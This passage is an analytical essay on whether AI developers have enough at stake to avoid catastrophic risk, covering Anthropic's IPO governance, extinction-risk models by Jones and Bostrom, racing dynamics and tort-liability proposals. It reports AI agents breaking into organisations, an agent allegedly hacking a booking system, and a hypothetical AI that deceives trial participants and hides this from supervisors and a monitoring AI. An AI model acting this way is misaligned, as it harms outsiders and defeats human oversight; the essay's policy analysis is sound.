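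The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more practical power. It can elect and remove four of the seven directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so higher profits give them no reason to approve a dangerous model. By Taleb's standard they also have no skin in the game, because a trustee who makes a disastrous mistake loses no money. Whether this is a weakness depends on what kind of financial exposure they would have instead. Paying trustees in shares would give them the same motives as investors, and making them personally liable for harm to outsiders might leave nobody willing to serve.

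According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the Trust if employees support them. Employees can vote on certain matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the equity they have pledged to charity. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders would lose their special power only if fewer than three of them stayed in Founder LLC for 90 days, after which a 450-day transition would begin. For now, outsiders mostly depend on the seven founders, who each own about $20 billion of shares.

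In November 2023, the mission-driven board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Money was probably not their only motive, since many admired Altman and the board explained very little. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they held no equity and could not sustain the decision against employees who held a great deal of it.

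In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after it performed poorly in safety evaluations, and Altman signaled that the company would not go ahead with its public offering amid the growing risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). These decisions cost OpenAI revenue or delayed its access to capital. But shareholders might have wanted them too, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and another unreliable model could have driven away customers and attracted more lawsuits. A developer would give better evidence that its mission outweighs profit if it withheld a model that was very profitable and safe for its customers but dangerous to people who don't use it.

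Companies have also loosened commitments when keeping them became a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. It abolished the cap in its 2025 restructuring, which increased what investors could gain from an extreme success but not what they could lose. In April 2025 it also revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

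On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that it would train and release new models only as fast as it could be confident of their safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. According to thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Its business plan relies on AI systems that help build better ones, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to build them. Amodei decides how confident he needs to be, so he could race whenever he feels confident enough without breaking his promise.

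Investors do not seem to expect Anthropic's mission to cost them much. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some might discount the shares because of the company's public purpose, and Anthropic warned them that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. Yet orders reached nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, and the shares opened 34% above the offer price. Some investors may have thought that a reputation for safety is good for business, and others may have expected enough growth to pay for a few cautious decisions, but the share price does not distinguish between these explanations.

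Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. At the end of September it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the offering raised tens of billions more, so it could afford to delay a model for several months. A delay of several years would be much harder, because most of the payments would still be due. The Trust could replace a majority of the directors, but the new directors would have to meet the same commitments.

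## Extinction risk when the developers would die too

An AI system that killed everyone would kill the founders of the company that built it, along with their children and friends. Limited liability and well-timed share sales can save people from losing money, but they would not help here, and the roughly $280 million that each of Anthropic's founders took out of its offering would be worthless. The people who build AI therefore seem to have as much skin in the game as anyone in the worst outcome, which is the best objection to the complaint that they have too little.

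Taleb and Sandis want cooks to taste their own food and hedge fund managers to keep as much of their own money as possible in their funds. AI developers seem to meet this standard for extinction risk, because they would die too.

Most airline passengers find it reassuring that the pilot would die with them in a crash, even though the lives of 300 passengers together matter far more than his. But the pilot also gains nothing by flying recklessly, knows a lot about what makes planes crash, and can refuse to take off in a storm without worrying that a rival will fly the same people through it. None of this is clearly true of an AI founder. Governments also license pilots instead of relying on their fear of death.

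### One life against eight billion

Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing human extinction and its founder values his own survival at $10 billion. The risk costs him $100 million. If the lives of all 8 billion people are worth $10 million each, the risk costs humanity $800 trillion, which is 8 million times as much. Economists often value an American life at about $10 million and lives in poorer countries at less, but even at $1 million each, the cost would be $80 trillion.

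A founder who thinks only of himself would accept this risk for any gain worth more than $100 million to him. If he owns $20 billion of shares, a 0.5% rise in the share price would add that much to their value.

The size of the total loss doesn't prove that the founder will decide badly, because AI could also benefit 8 billion people. For someone who values his life at $10 million, a 1% risk of death is equivalent to losing $100,000. If everyone valued their lives at that amount and success were worth $150,000 to each person, everyone would have reason to want the project. Scale creates a conflict between the founder's interests and other people's only if he gains more than they do, relative to what he could lose, or if extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths it causes.

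Taleb thinks extinction is much worse than that sum. Resilience's *Ruin is forever (revisited)* (2018) quotes a draft chapter of *Skin in the Game* in which he writes, "I am renewable, not humanity or the ecosystem." According to *Po nan Jwèt la*, a review of the finished book, one of its figures ranks risks by whose survival they concern, with family and friends near the bottom and humanity and the ecosystem at the top. On this view, a founder who stakes his own life is still risking less than he imposes on humanity, and sharing the danger does not give him the right to impose it.

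Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of ruin, which they define as a loss from which a system can't recover. They treat the harm of ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth. Small risks also add up when people keep taking them. If every new generation of AI models carried a 1% risk of extinction, the chance of extinction within 50 generations would be about 39%.

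That arithmetic assumes that the risk doesn't fall. If the first generation carried a 1% risk and each later one was half as dangerous as the one before, the total would never exceed about 2%. Treating extinction as an infinite loss causes a deeper problem. If refusing to build AI also leaves some chance of extinction, perhaps from an engineered disease that AI could have stopped, both choices have an infinite expected loss and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero because the Earth has survived natural shocks for 3 billion years, but that record doesn't cover engineered diseases or nuclear war.

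Counting people who don't exist yet can make extinction far worse than the sum of the deaths, even if no loss is treated as infinite. At about 130 million births a year, another thousand years would add 130 billion people, about 16 times the present population. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing those births harms anyone. Someone who thinks it doesn't, and who counts only the interests of people already alive, holds a person-affecting view.

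### What the builders could gain

A founder might accept more risk than other people because success would make him richer, more powerful or longer-lived. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives a reason to think money is the weakest of these incentives.

In the first of the Stanford economist's two models, each year of intensive AI use raises consumption per person by a rate g but carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society should continue until

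v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by c, a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so v is now about 6. With growth of 10% and a 1% danger, society should continue until v reaches 10. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need of extra money.

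How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and involves a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones also tries a function in which a parameter γ sets how sharply the value falls. When γ is 2, well-being is

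u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

with today's average American consumption counted as 1. Well-being is now 6 and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. In this case v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, after four and a half years and with a 4% chance of extinction. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should stop at once under either assumption, because v is already above the new target of 5. Jones made up both danger figures to show how sensitive the answer is.

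Under the same formula, poor people would be more willing to gamble and rich people much less. When γ is 2, an average American would accept up to a 7.7% risk of death to double his consumption permanently. Someone who consumes a quarter as much would accept up to 40%, but someone who consumes 100 times as much would refuse anything above 0.07%. Jones makes the general point but does not calculate these percentages.

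A billionaire who cared only about his own comfort should therefore be more frightened of AI than almost anyone, and the shared-fate objection is strongest in this case. But the result depends on the choice of utility function. Under logarithmic utility, the very rich person would still accept an extinction risk of about 6%. The result is also less informative about founders who want to be remembered for the most important invention in history, who want to decide how others use it, or who plan to give most of their money away.

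A longer life is a much better reason to gamble. Jones's second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction, after which AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite at once. These are the highest risks that society should accept:

| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
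|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, the future without AI has a value of 325 in the model's units. Faster growth raises that to about 342, so an extinction risk above 4.9% would outweigh the gain. Infinite consumption raises it only to 350, because well-being has a ceiling. But halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, raises it to 458 even with fast growth rather than infinite consumption. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the model the way extra consumption does.

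One person who discounted the future by 1% a year would have the same cut-offs. Suppose a founder expects AI to give him both faster growth and a doubled life expectancy, while an outsider expects only the growth. At a 10% risk of extinction, the founder should want to go ahead and the outsider should want him to stop, even though extinction would kill them both. But a treatment that doubled life expectancy would be hard to reserve for a few insiders, and if everyone received it, everyone would have the same reason as the founder to take the risk.

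### Risky surgery for the whole population

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes that argument for everyone now alive. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

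(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

That figure comes from a choice between launching immediately and never launching, with every year of life counting equally. Under the same rule, a person should accept a 90% chance of dying today for a 10% chance of living 1,400 years. Few people would, and Bostrom admits that many would refuse even a coin flip between death and a doubled lifespan. If medical advances from superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

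His next model lets people wait while safety research makes the system less dangerous. If the death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and the risk of catastrophe declines at a rate r, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With Bostrom's death rates and a risk that declines by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die of ordinary causes that year when they would have survived an immediate launch. The wait is nine years if the risk starts at 50% and eight months if it starts at 20%.

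Bostrom's later models discount distant years and account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, which makes the waits longer. They also assume that safety research will go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. In many of them, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

The same formula gives a very different answer when the goal is humanity's survival. Suppose that humanity otherwise faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year (an invented figure) and that safe superintelligence would remove it. Someone who cared only about the survival of the species would launch when the risk of launching had fallen to about 0.9%, which would take 38 years from a starting risk of 50%. A founder who expects to die within a few decades anyway has reason to launch sooner, so the fear of death that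 was supposed to make founders careful can also make them hurry. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) likewise finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

Waiting also has a downside: at 170,000 deaths a day, more than 2 billion people would die during those 38 years, and AI might have saved many of them. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in this paper and leaves future generations for later work. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

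Giving more weight to future people does not always favor caution. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk falls toward zero if AI only makes people richer, but rises above 90% if AI also halves mortality, because the model then gives great weight to a larger and longer-lived population. This result comes from comparing AI now with no AI at all, and Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the danger has fallen. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of pausing to his model. After a later correction to the code, a pause was best in some cases.

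In both papers, people outside the companies can have better reasons to accept the risk than founders do. Bostrom expects old, sick and poor people to prefer an earlier launch than people with comfortable lives do. A 75-year-old with heart disease might accept a risk that a healthy 45-year-old billionaire should refuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. Many other families have the same reason to want faster research.

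But nobody has asked the 75-year-old, or anyone else outside the industry, for consent. The statistician Olle Häggström finds the case for speeding up "abhorrent". In *Full speed ahead*, he says that he is 58 and that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether he will reach 65. A surgeon may be right that an operation is worth the risk, but he still needs the patient's consent, especially if he would also become famous for it. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate "profits and glory", but he leaves this out of his models.

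### The most optimistic builder

Even a founder with nothing special to gain will build a dangerous system if he believes it is safe. The loss he expects is the value he places on his life multiplied by the probability he assigns to dying. If he values his life at $10 billion and thinks the risk is one in a million, he expects a loss of only $10,000, even if the true risk is 10%.

Such mistakes become more dangerous when several developers can each act alone. Suppose ten developers could build a system with a 10% risk of extinction, and all of them would refuse if they knew the risk. They estimate it independently, and each has a one-in-six chance of wrongly concluding that the system is safe enough. The chance that at least one builds it is then 84%, compared with 17% if only one developer could.

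Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the prize. The curse would affect even ten developers who all cared only about humanity. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise people in this position to take account of what the others decide. If nine capable developers have declined to build something, the tenth should doubt its own estimate.

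Real AI developers' estimates of the risk are probably not independent, because their staff read the same research and move between companies. This makes it less likely that only one company will be wrong, but more likely that they all will be. People who think the danger is intolerable are also less likely to start an AI company or stay at one. Some people with grim estimates do work at these companies, including Evan Hubinger, who gave his while at Anthropic.

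The heads of AI companies do not claim that the risk is negligible either. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go really badly with AI, and in 2024 Elon Musk put the chance of a bad outcome at 10% to 20%. These figures were off the cuff, and "badly" can mean something short of extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people acted quickly and wisely.

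Amodei (2026) sounded more confident in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

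The overall risk can be 25% and the risk with the right choices very small, provided that many people are likely to make the wrong choices. But the promise to stop would restrain Anthropic only after its leaders had changed their minds, and they founded the company because they thought they could make AI safer. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

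Amodei also believes that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer than it would be without the company. Someone who believes this has a reason to build AI if he fears death. Suppose a founder thinks his own system would carry a 5% risk of extinction and his rival's a 20% risk, and that only the first system finished matters. He would put his chance of dying at 20% if he stays out, and at 12.5% if he competes with an even chance of finishing first. His rival may believe the opposite, so each would race to protect himself from the other's system.

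### If someone else will build it anyway

A founder who correctly estimates the danger, and thinks his own company is no safer than the others, may still gain little safety by stopping. Suppose that three developers each have a 3% chance of causing extinction, for a combined risk of about 8.7%. If one stops and the other two continue, its founder has given up his business and still faces a 5.9% risk. He would avoid the danger entirely if all three stopped. Stopping alone helps him even less if the remaining companies hire his researchers to continue their work.

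Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to build in, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of skill minus safety. The winner's safety level is also the chance that the world avoids disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at

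1 − e,

where e measures the enmity between them. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and both teams know that the leader's advantage in skill is 0.2. The weaker team can overtake by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's, and it will do so whenever it can. The leader prevents this by reducing its own safety to 0.2, since the weaker team can't go below zero, and this leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5, because the weaker team would still gain nothing by overtaking. If enmity is no greater than the leader's advantage, the leader can choose complete safety.

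In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, every team suffers fully from a disaster and knows exactly how likely it is. The race is still dangerous because the teams also fear losing. Extra teams can make it more dangerous, and so can better information about who is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such information helps companies show restraint because they can watch each other and respond, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's teams choose their safety level only once.

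Very high enmity seems an odd assumption for rival companies. For Anthropic's founders, losing customers to OpenAI would be much less bad than dying. But even moderate enmity can be dangerous when the lead is small. In the two-team example, enmity of 0.1 and an advantage of 0.02 would again give an 80% chance of disaster. Bostrom says that it is unclear which AI developer is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months.

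Politicians sometimes talk as if enmity were close to 1. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and Scott Bessent as saying that nothing else would matter if China were ahead. The article also describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two rivals choose whether to race or pause. In one situation, both would like to pause but neither trusts the other. In another, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting once it believes a catastrophe would be bad enough, so a shared danger can restrain rivals who both take it seriously.

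In his September essay, Amodei proposes an agreement to try to overcome this problem. He gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and he thinks that a swarm as badly behaved as the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature because researchers could learn little about dangerous behavior from the weak models of the time. They could learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

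His plan begins with placing outside evaluators in each company, where they could verify that it was keeping its commitments. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, the United States would try to reach an agreement with China. Coordination is essential to his argument because it would let developers slow down without losing commercial advantage. A founder who slowed down alone would bear all the losses from the delay while still facing the risk of being killed by a rival's system.

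Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's unilateral promise not to use a new frontier model for AI research during the first 14 days after training. Amodei calls the waiting period a first small step, but Häggström finds it wholly inadequate. He compares AI developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to about 85. A concession of about two weeks is what one would expect from a company that fears both the danger and being overtaken.

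The larger steps depend on governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had made agreement with China harder by asking for tighter controls on its access to advanced chips, so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. A slowdown would also be hard to verify. Satellites can count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions, as The New Indian Express points out.

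Still, several rival developers have been willing to discuss slowing down, which suggests that fear of a shared disaster has some effect on them. They might well be less careful if they expected to survive it.

### When nobody can collect

If fear of their own deaths doesn't deter developers enough from risking extinction, liability can't make up the shortfall. The amount a developer pays stops rising once the harm exceeds what the developer owns, and it falls to zero if everyone dies, because there would be no victims to sue, no court to hear them and no use for money. Setting higher damages for extinction would therefore not increase what the developer pays.

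A developer might pay no damages even for a catastrophe that fell far short of extinction. A catastrophe that left a billion survivors might destroy the courts, banks and companies that any award would depend on. Even if a court survived, the developer's assets might be worthless and its insurers might have failed. This is the uninsurable risk, harm so large that nobody could collect damages for it from the developer or its insurers. A founder who expects that nobody could make him pay after such a disaster has no legal reason to prevent it, however strict the law is.

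So any remedy for this kind of harm has to act beforehand. The law could make developers pay a deposit before they deploy a system, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes, or pay punitive damages for near misses. It could also restrict the system directly. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the most advanced systems progress. Taleb and colleagues would go much further and require near-certainty about safety from anyone whose action might ruin the whole world.

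Probably no developer could meet that standard for a very capable new AI system, so it would in effect ban such systems. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programs or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might also refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. A weaker standard would allow more of the useful systems but leave some chance of a disaster that nobody could pay for.

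Regulators applying either standard can't wait for proof that a system would cause a catastrophe because, as Taleb and colleagues point out, that proof would come too late. The rules have to respond to what people can observe before a catastrophe, such as a failed safety test, a model that escapes its test environment, or an accident that did little damage but could have done far more.

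## Strict liability and punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make AI developers pay punitive damages for catastrophes that nearly happened. If a system hurts a few people in a way that could easily have led to a disaster, the developer would compensate them and also pay for the disaster it had risked. Courts could then collect the money before a disaster left the developer bankrupt or the courts unable to function. Weil would combine these damages with strict liability, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

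### What careful developers don't pay for

Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Suppose that a developer gains $4 million each time it tests a new agent on the open internet, after paying for every precaution a court would expect. Each test still has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 billion of harm to outsiders, which averages $5 million per test. Society loses an average of $1 million on each test, but under negligence the developer pays for none of the harm, so it profits by continuing to test. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay for all of the harm, so it would either stop or look for a new precaution that made the tests worth doing.

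In 1980, Shavell made this argument about risky activities in general. It is strongest where the injurer alone controls the risk, because full compensation gives victims less reason to take their own precautions, such as protecting a company's passwords. Ordinary people can do almost nothing to protect themselves from an engineered virus, so many of the catastrophes people fear from AI fit this condition well.

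In Noema, Weil gives the example of running someone over with his SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. He expects courts to be equally reluctant to ask whether a developer should have trained or released a poorly understood AI system at all.

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this underestimates negligence law. Releasing a model despite a large remaining danger can itself be negligent, and he cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A similar ruling could cover the most reckless AI releases. But if a jury thought a release was justified, the developer would still pay nothing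 for the harm the model caused.

Strict liability also has the weakness that Shavell found in cases where the harm would bankrupt the injurer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose between three sets of safety measures. From his figures one can work out the average cost of each choice, including the safety measures:

| Spending on safety | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to the developer under strict liability | Cost to society |
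|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer would spend $10 million. Under negligence it would spend $50 million if courts accepted that as reasonable care, because it would then owe nothing. If courts demanded $200 million, the developer would do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy, at an average cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan's figures therefore don't support his view that negligence would also give it a significant incentive to spend $200 million. Neither rule produces the best result for society, because the company can't be made to pay more than $5 billion under either.

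### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting or storing explosives in a populated area. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The older *Restatement (Second)* treats common usage as only one of six factors, which also include how severe the harm could be and how much the activity is worth to the community.

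The most advanced AI meets the first condition if Weil is right that nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* uses the break-ins of July 2026 as an example, when OpenAI's agents breached at least four organizations and OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was involved. But according to the essay, OpenAI had tested the model with few safeguards. The break-ins are therefore weak evidence of a danger that remains after reasonable care. A break-in by the agents of a developer that had taken every known precaution would be much better evidence.

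Courts could decide the common usage condition either way. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, which suggests the activity is uncommon. However, the *Restatement (Third)* gives electricity lines and gas mains as examples of common usage because they reach most buildings, even though a single company may run them. A court could take the same view of chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use. Ramakrishnan also expects many more companies to become able to build models with dangerous capabilities, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

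Courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous products, such as guns, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. The doctrine therefore fits tests that a developer runs itself better than products it sells. OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but a developer whose chatbot helped a terrorist could argue that, like a gun seller, it only supplied a product that someone else misused.

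Supporters could limit strict liability to models with unusually dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan asks where the limit would be. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds weaknesses in complicated software would, or one that finds them only in simple software. He thinks a court could decide only by weighing dangers against benefits, as it would in a negligence case anyway. This is a problem for judges more than for legislators, who often choose somewhat arbitrary thresholds. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) also notes that judges are quite hesitant to add to the activities subject to strict liability.

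### A bill that starts at 100 deaths

A legislature could settle these questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would declare that developing, training and releasing the most advanced models is abnormally dangerous. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. They would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The harm could come from one event or build up over 12 months.

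The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary published with the bill in July, gives two main reasons for the legislation: some danger remains even with safeguards in place, and victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Under the bill, victims could recover full damages from any developer that contributed to the model, and developers could not use contracts to shift that liability to their customers. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Developers would include a parent company that manages the work day to day, so such a parent could not protect its assets by moving dangerous research into a small subsidiary.

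The bill is almost the reverse of Illinois's SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability at similar thresholds. It would probably make the biggest difference for disasters that a developer could pay for, perhaps between $1 billion and a few hundred billion. It would do little about larger ones. In the earlier example of a developer worth $500 billion and a 1% chance of $20 trillion of harm, the company was already liable for all of the harm, and its shareholders still wanted to go ahead.

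The bill doesn't provide for punitive damages either, and it doesn't apply to accidents below its thresholds. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and did $50 million of damage before someone stopped it, victims would have to rely on existing law, even if the accident had nearly become a global disaster.

### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which nobody could collect compensation. He proposes collecting the money earlier, from developers whose systems cause smaller harms they can pay for.

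He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into taking part, and then hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. But the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion. That risk was worth

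0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each of the 100 victims would receive another $20 million. Awards of this size would also give victims a strong reason to sue, which Hugging Face apparently lacked.

Only risks too large to insure would count toward the punitive award, because ordinary damages can deal with the rest. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said insurance policies seemed to stop at around $10 billion, though he had used $1 trillion in his paper. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for developers that could show they had more insurance.

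Weil's example charges the developer once, for the full $2 billion. That makes it pay for the whole risk only if a near miss is certain to happen. If systems like this one caused a near miss only half the time, the award would have to be $4 billion. In general, if p is the chance of catastrophe, L the harm it would do and q the chance of a near miss, the right award is

p × L / q.

In the case of the $500 billion developer, p × L is 1% of $20 trillion, or $200 billion. The award then depends on how often near misses happen:

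| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Most the developer could pay | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| 50% | $400 billion | $400 billion | $200 billion |
| 40% | $500 billion | $500 billion | $200 billion |
| 20% | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| 5% | $4 trillion | $500 billion | $25 billion |

If a near miss happens half the time, a $400 billion award makes the developer expect to pay for the whole risk. Shareholders, who would gain $94 billion on average from the project under ordinary liability, would instead lose about $104 billion, close to society's loss of $101 billion, so they would cancel it. If a near miss happens one time in five, the award has to be $1 trillion, which the developer can't pay.

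An award that bankrupts the developer still deters it somewhat. At one in five, shareholders would lose about $25 billion on average from this project, so they would still drop it. But if success were worth $150 billion instead of $100 billion, they would expect to gain about $15 billion and would go ahead, even though society would lose more than $50 billion. Even $400 billion may be too much to collect, because the developer would have to raise most of it from investors just after an alarming accident.

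The awards can also make developers safer without stopping them. Under ordinary liability, the shareholders refused to spend $10 billion on a precaution that would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%, because it was worth only $5.4 billion to them. If near misses happened half the time, the same precaution would reduce the award from $400 billion to $40 billion and save them $180 billion on average. They would pay for it and then expect to gain about $69 billion from the project, almost exactly what society would gain. This works only if the jury recognizes that the precaution made a catastrophe less likely. If it awarded $400 billion after every near miss, the precaution would again be worth little to shareholders unless it also prevented near misses.

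### Which small accidents should cost the most

Weil's second factor is how much the precautions against the small accident would also help prevent the large one. Suppose the $500 billion developer faces two kinds of accident, each with a 50% chance of happening. Its agents might break into other companies' computers, or its chatbot might miscalculate patients' doses of a medicine. If either accident cost $200 billion in punitive damages, the developer could save $100 billion on average by fixing the chatbot's arithmetic, which would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

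A court that followed Weil might instead charge $360 billion for a break-in and $40 billion for a dosing error. The developer would still expect to pay $200 billion in total, but preventing break-ins would now save it $180 billion and preventing dosing errors only $20 billion.

By this logic, an accident with trivial consequences can justify a large damages award. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, after which the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer lost only a place in a class, but a developer that stopped its agents from hacking booking systems would probably make more serious break-ins less likely too.

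The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler scheme in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that it overpowers everyone else, which Hanson considers unlikely. Under strict liability, the developer would owe

(M + H) × Fᴺ,

where H is the harm to the victims and M and F are numbers set in advance. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. They include self-improvement, deception, poor monitoring by the owner and an AI system fighting its owner for control.

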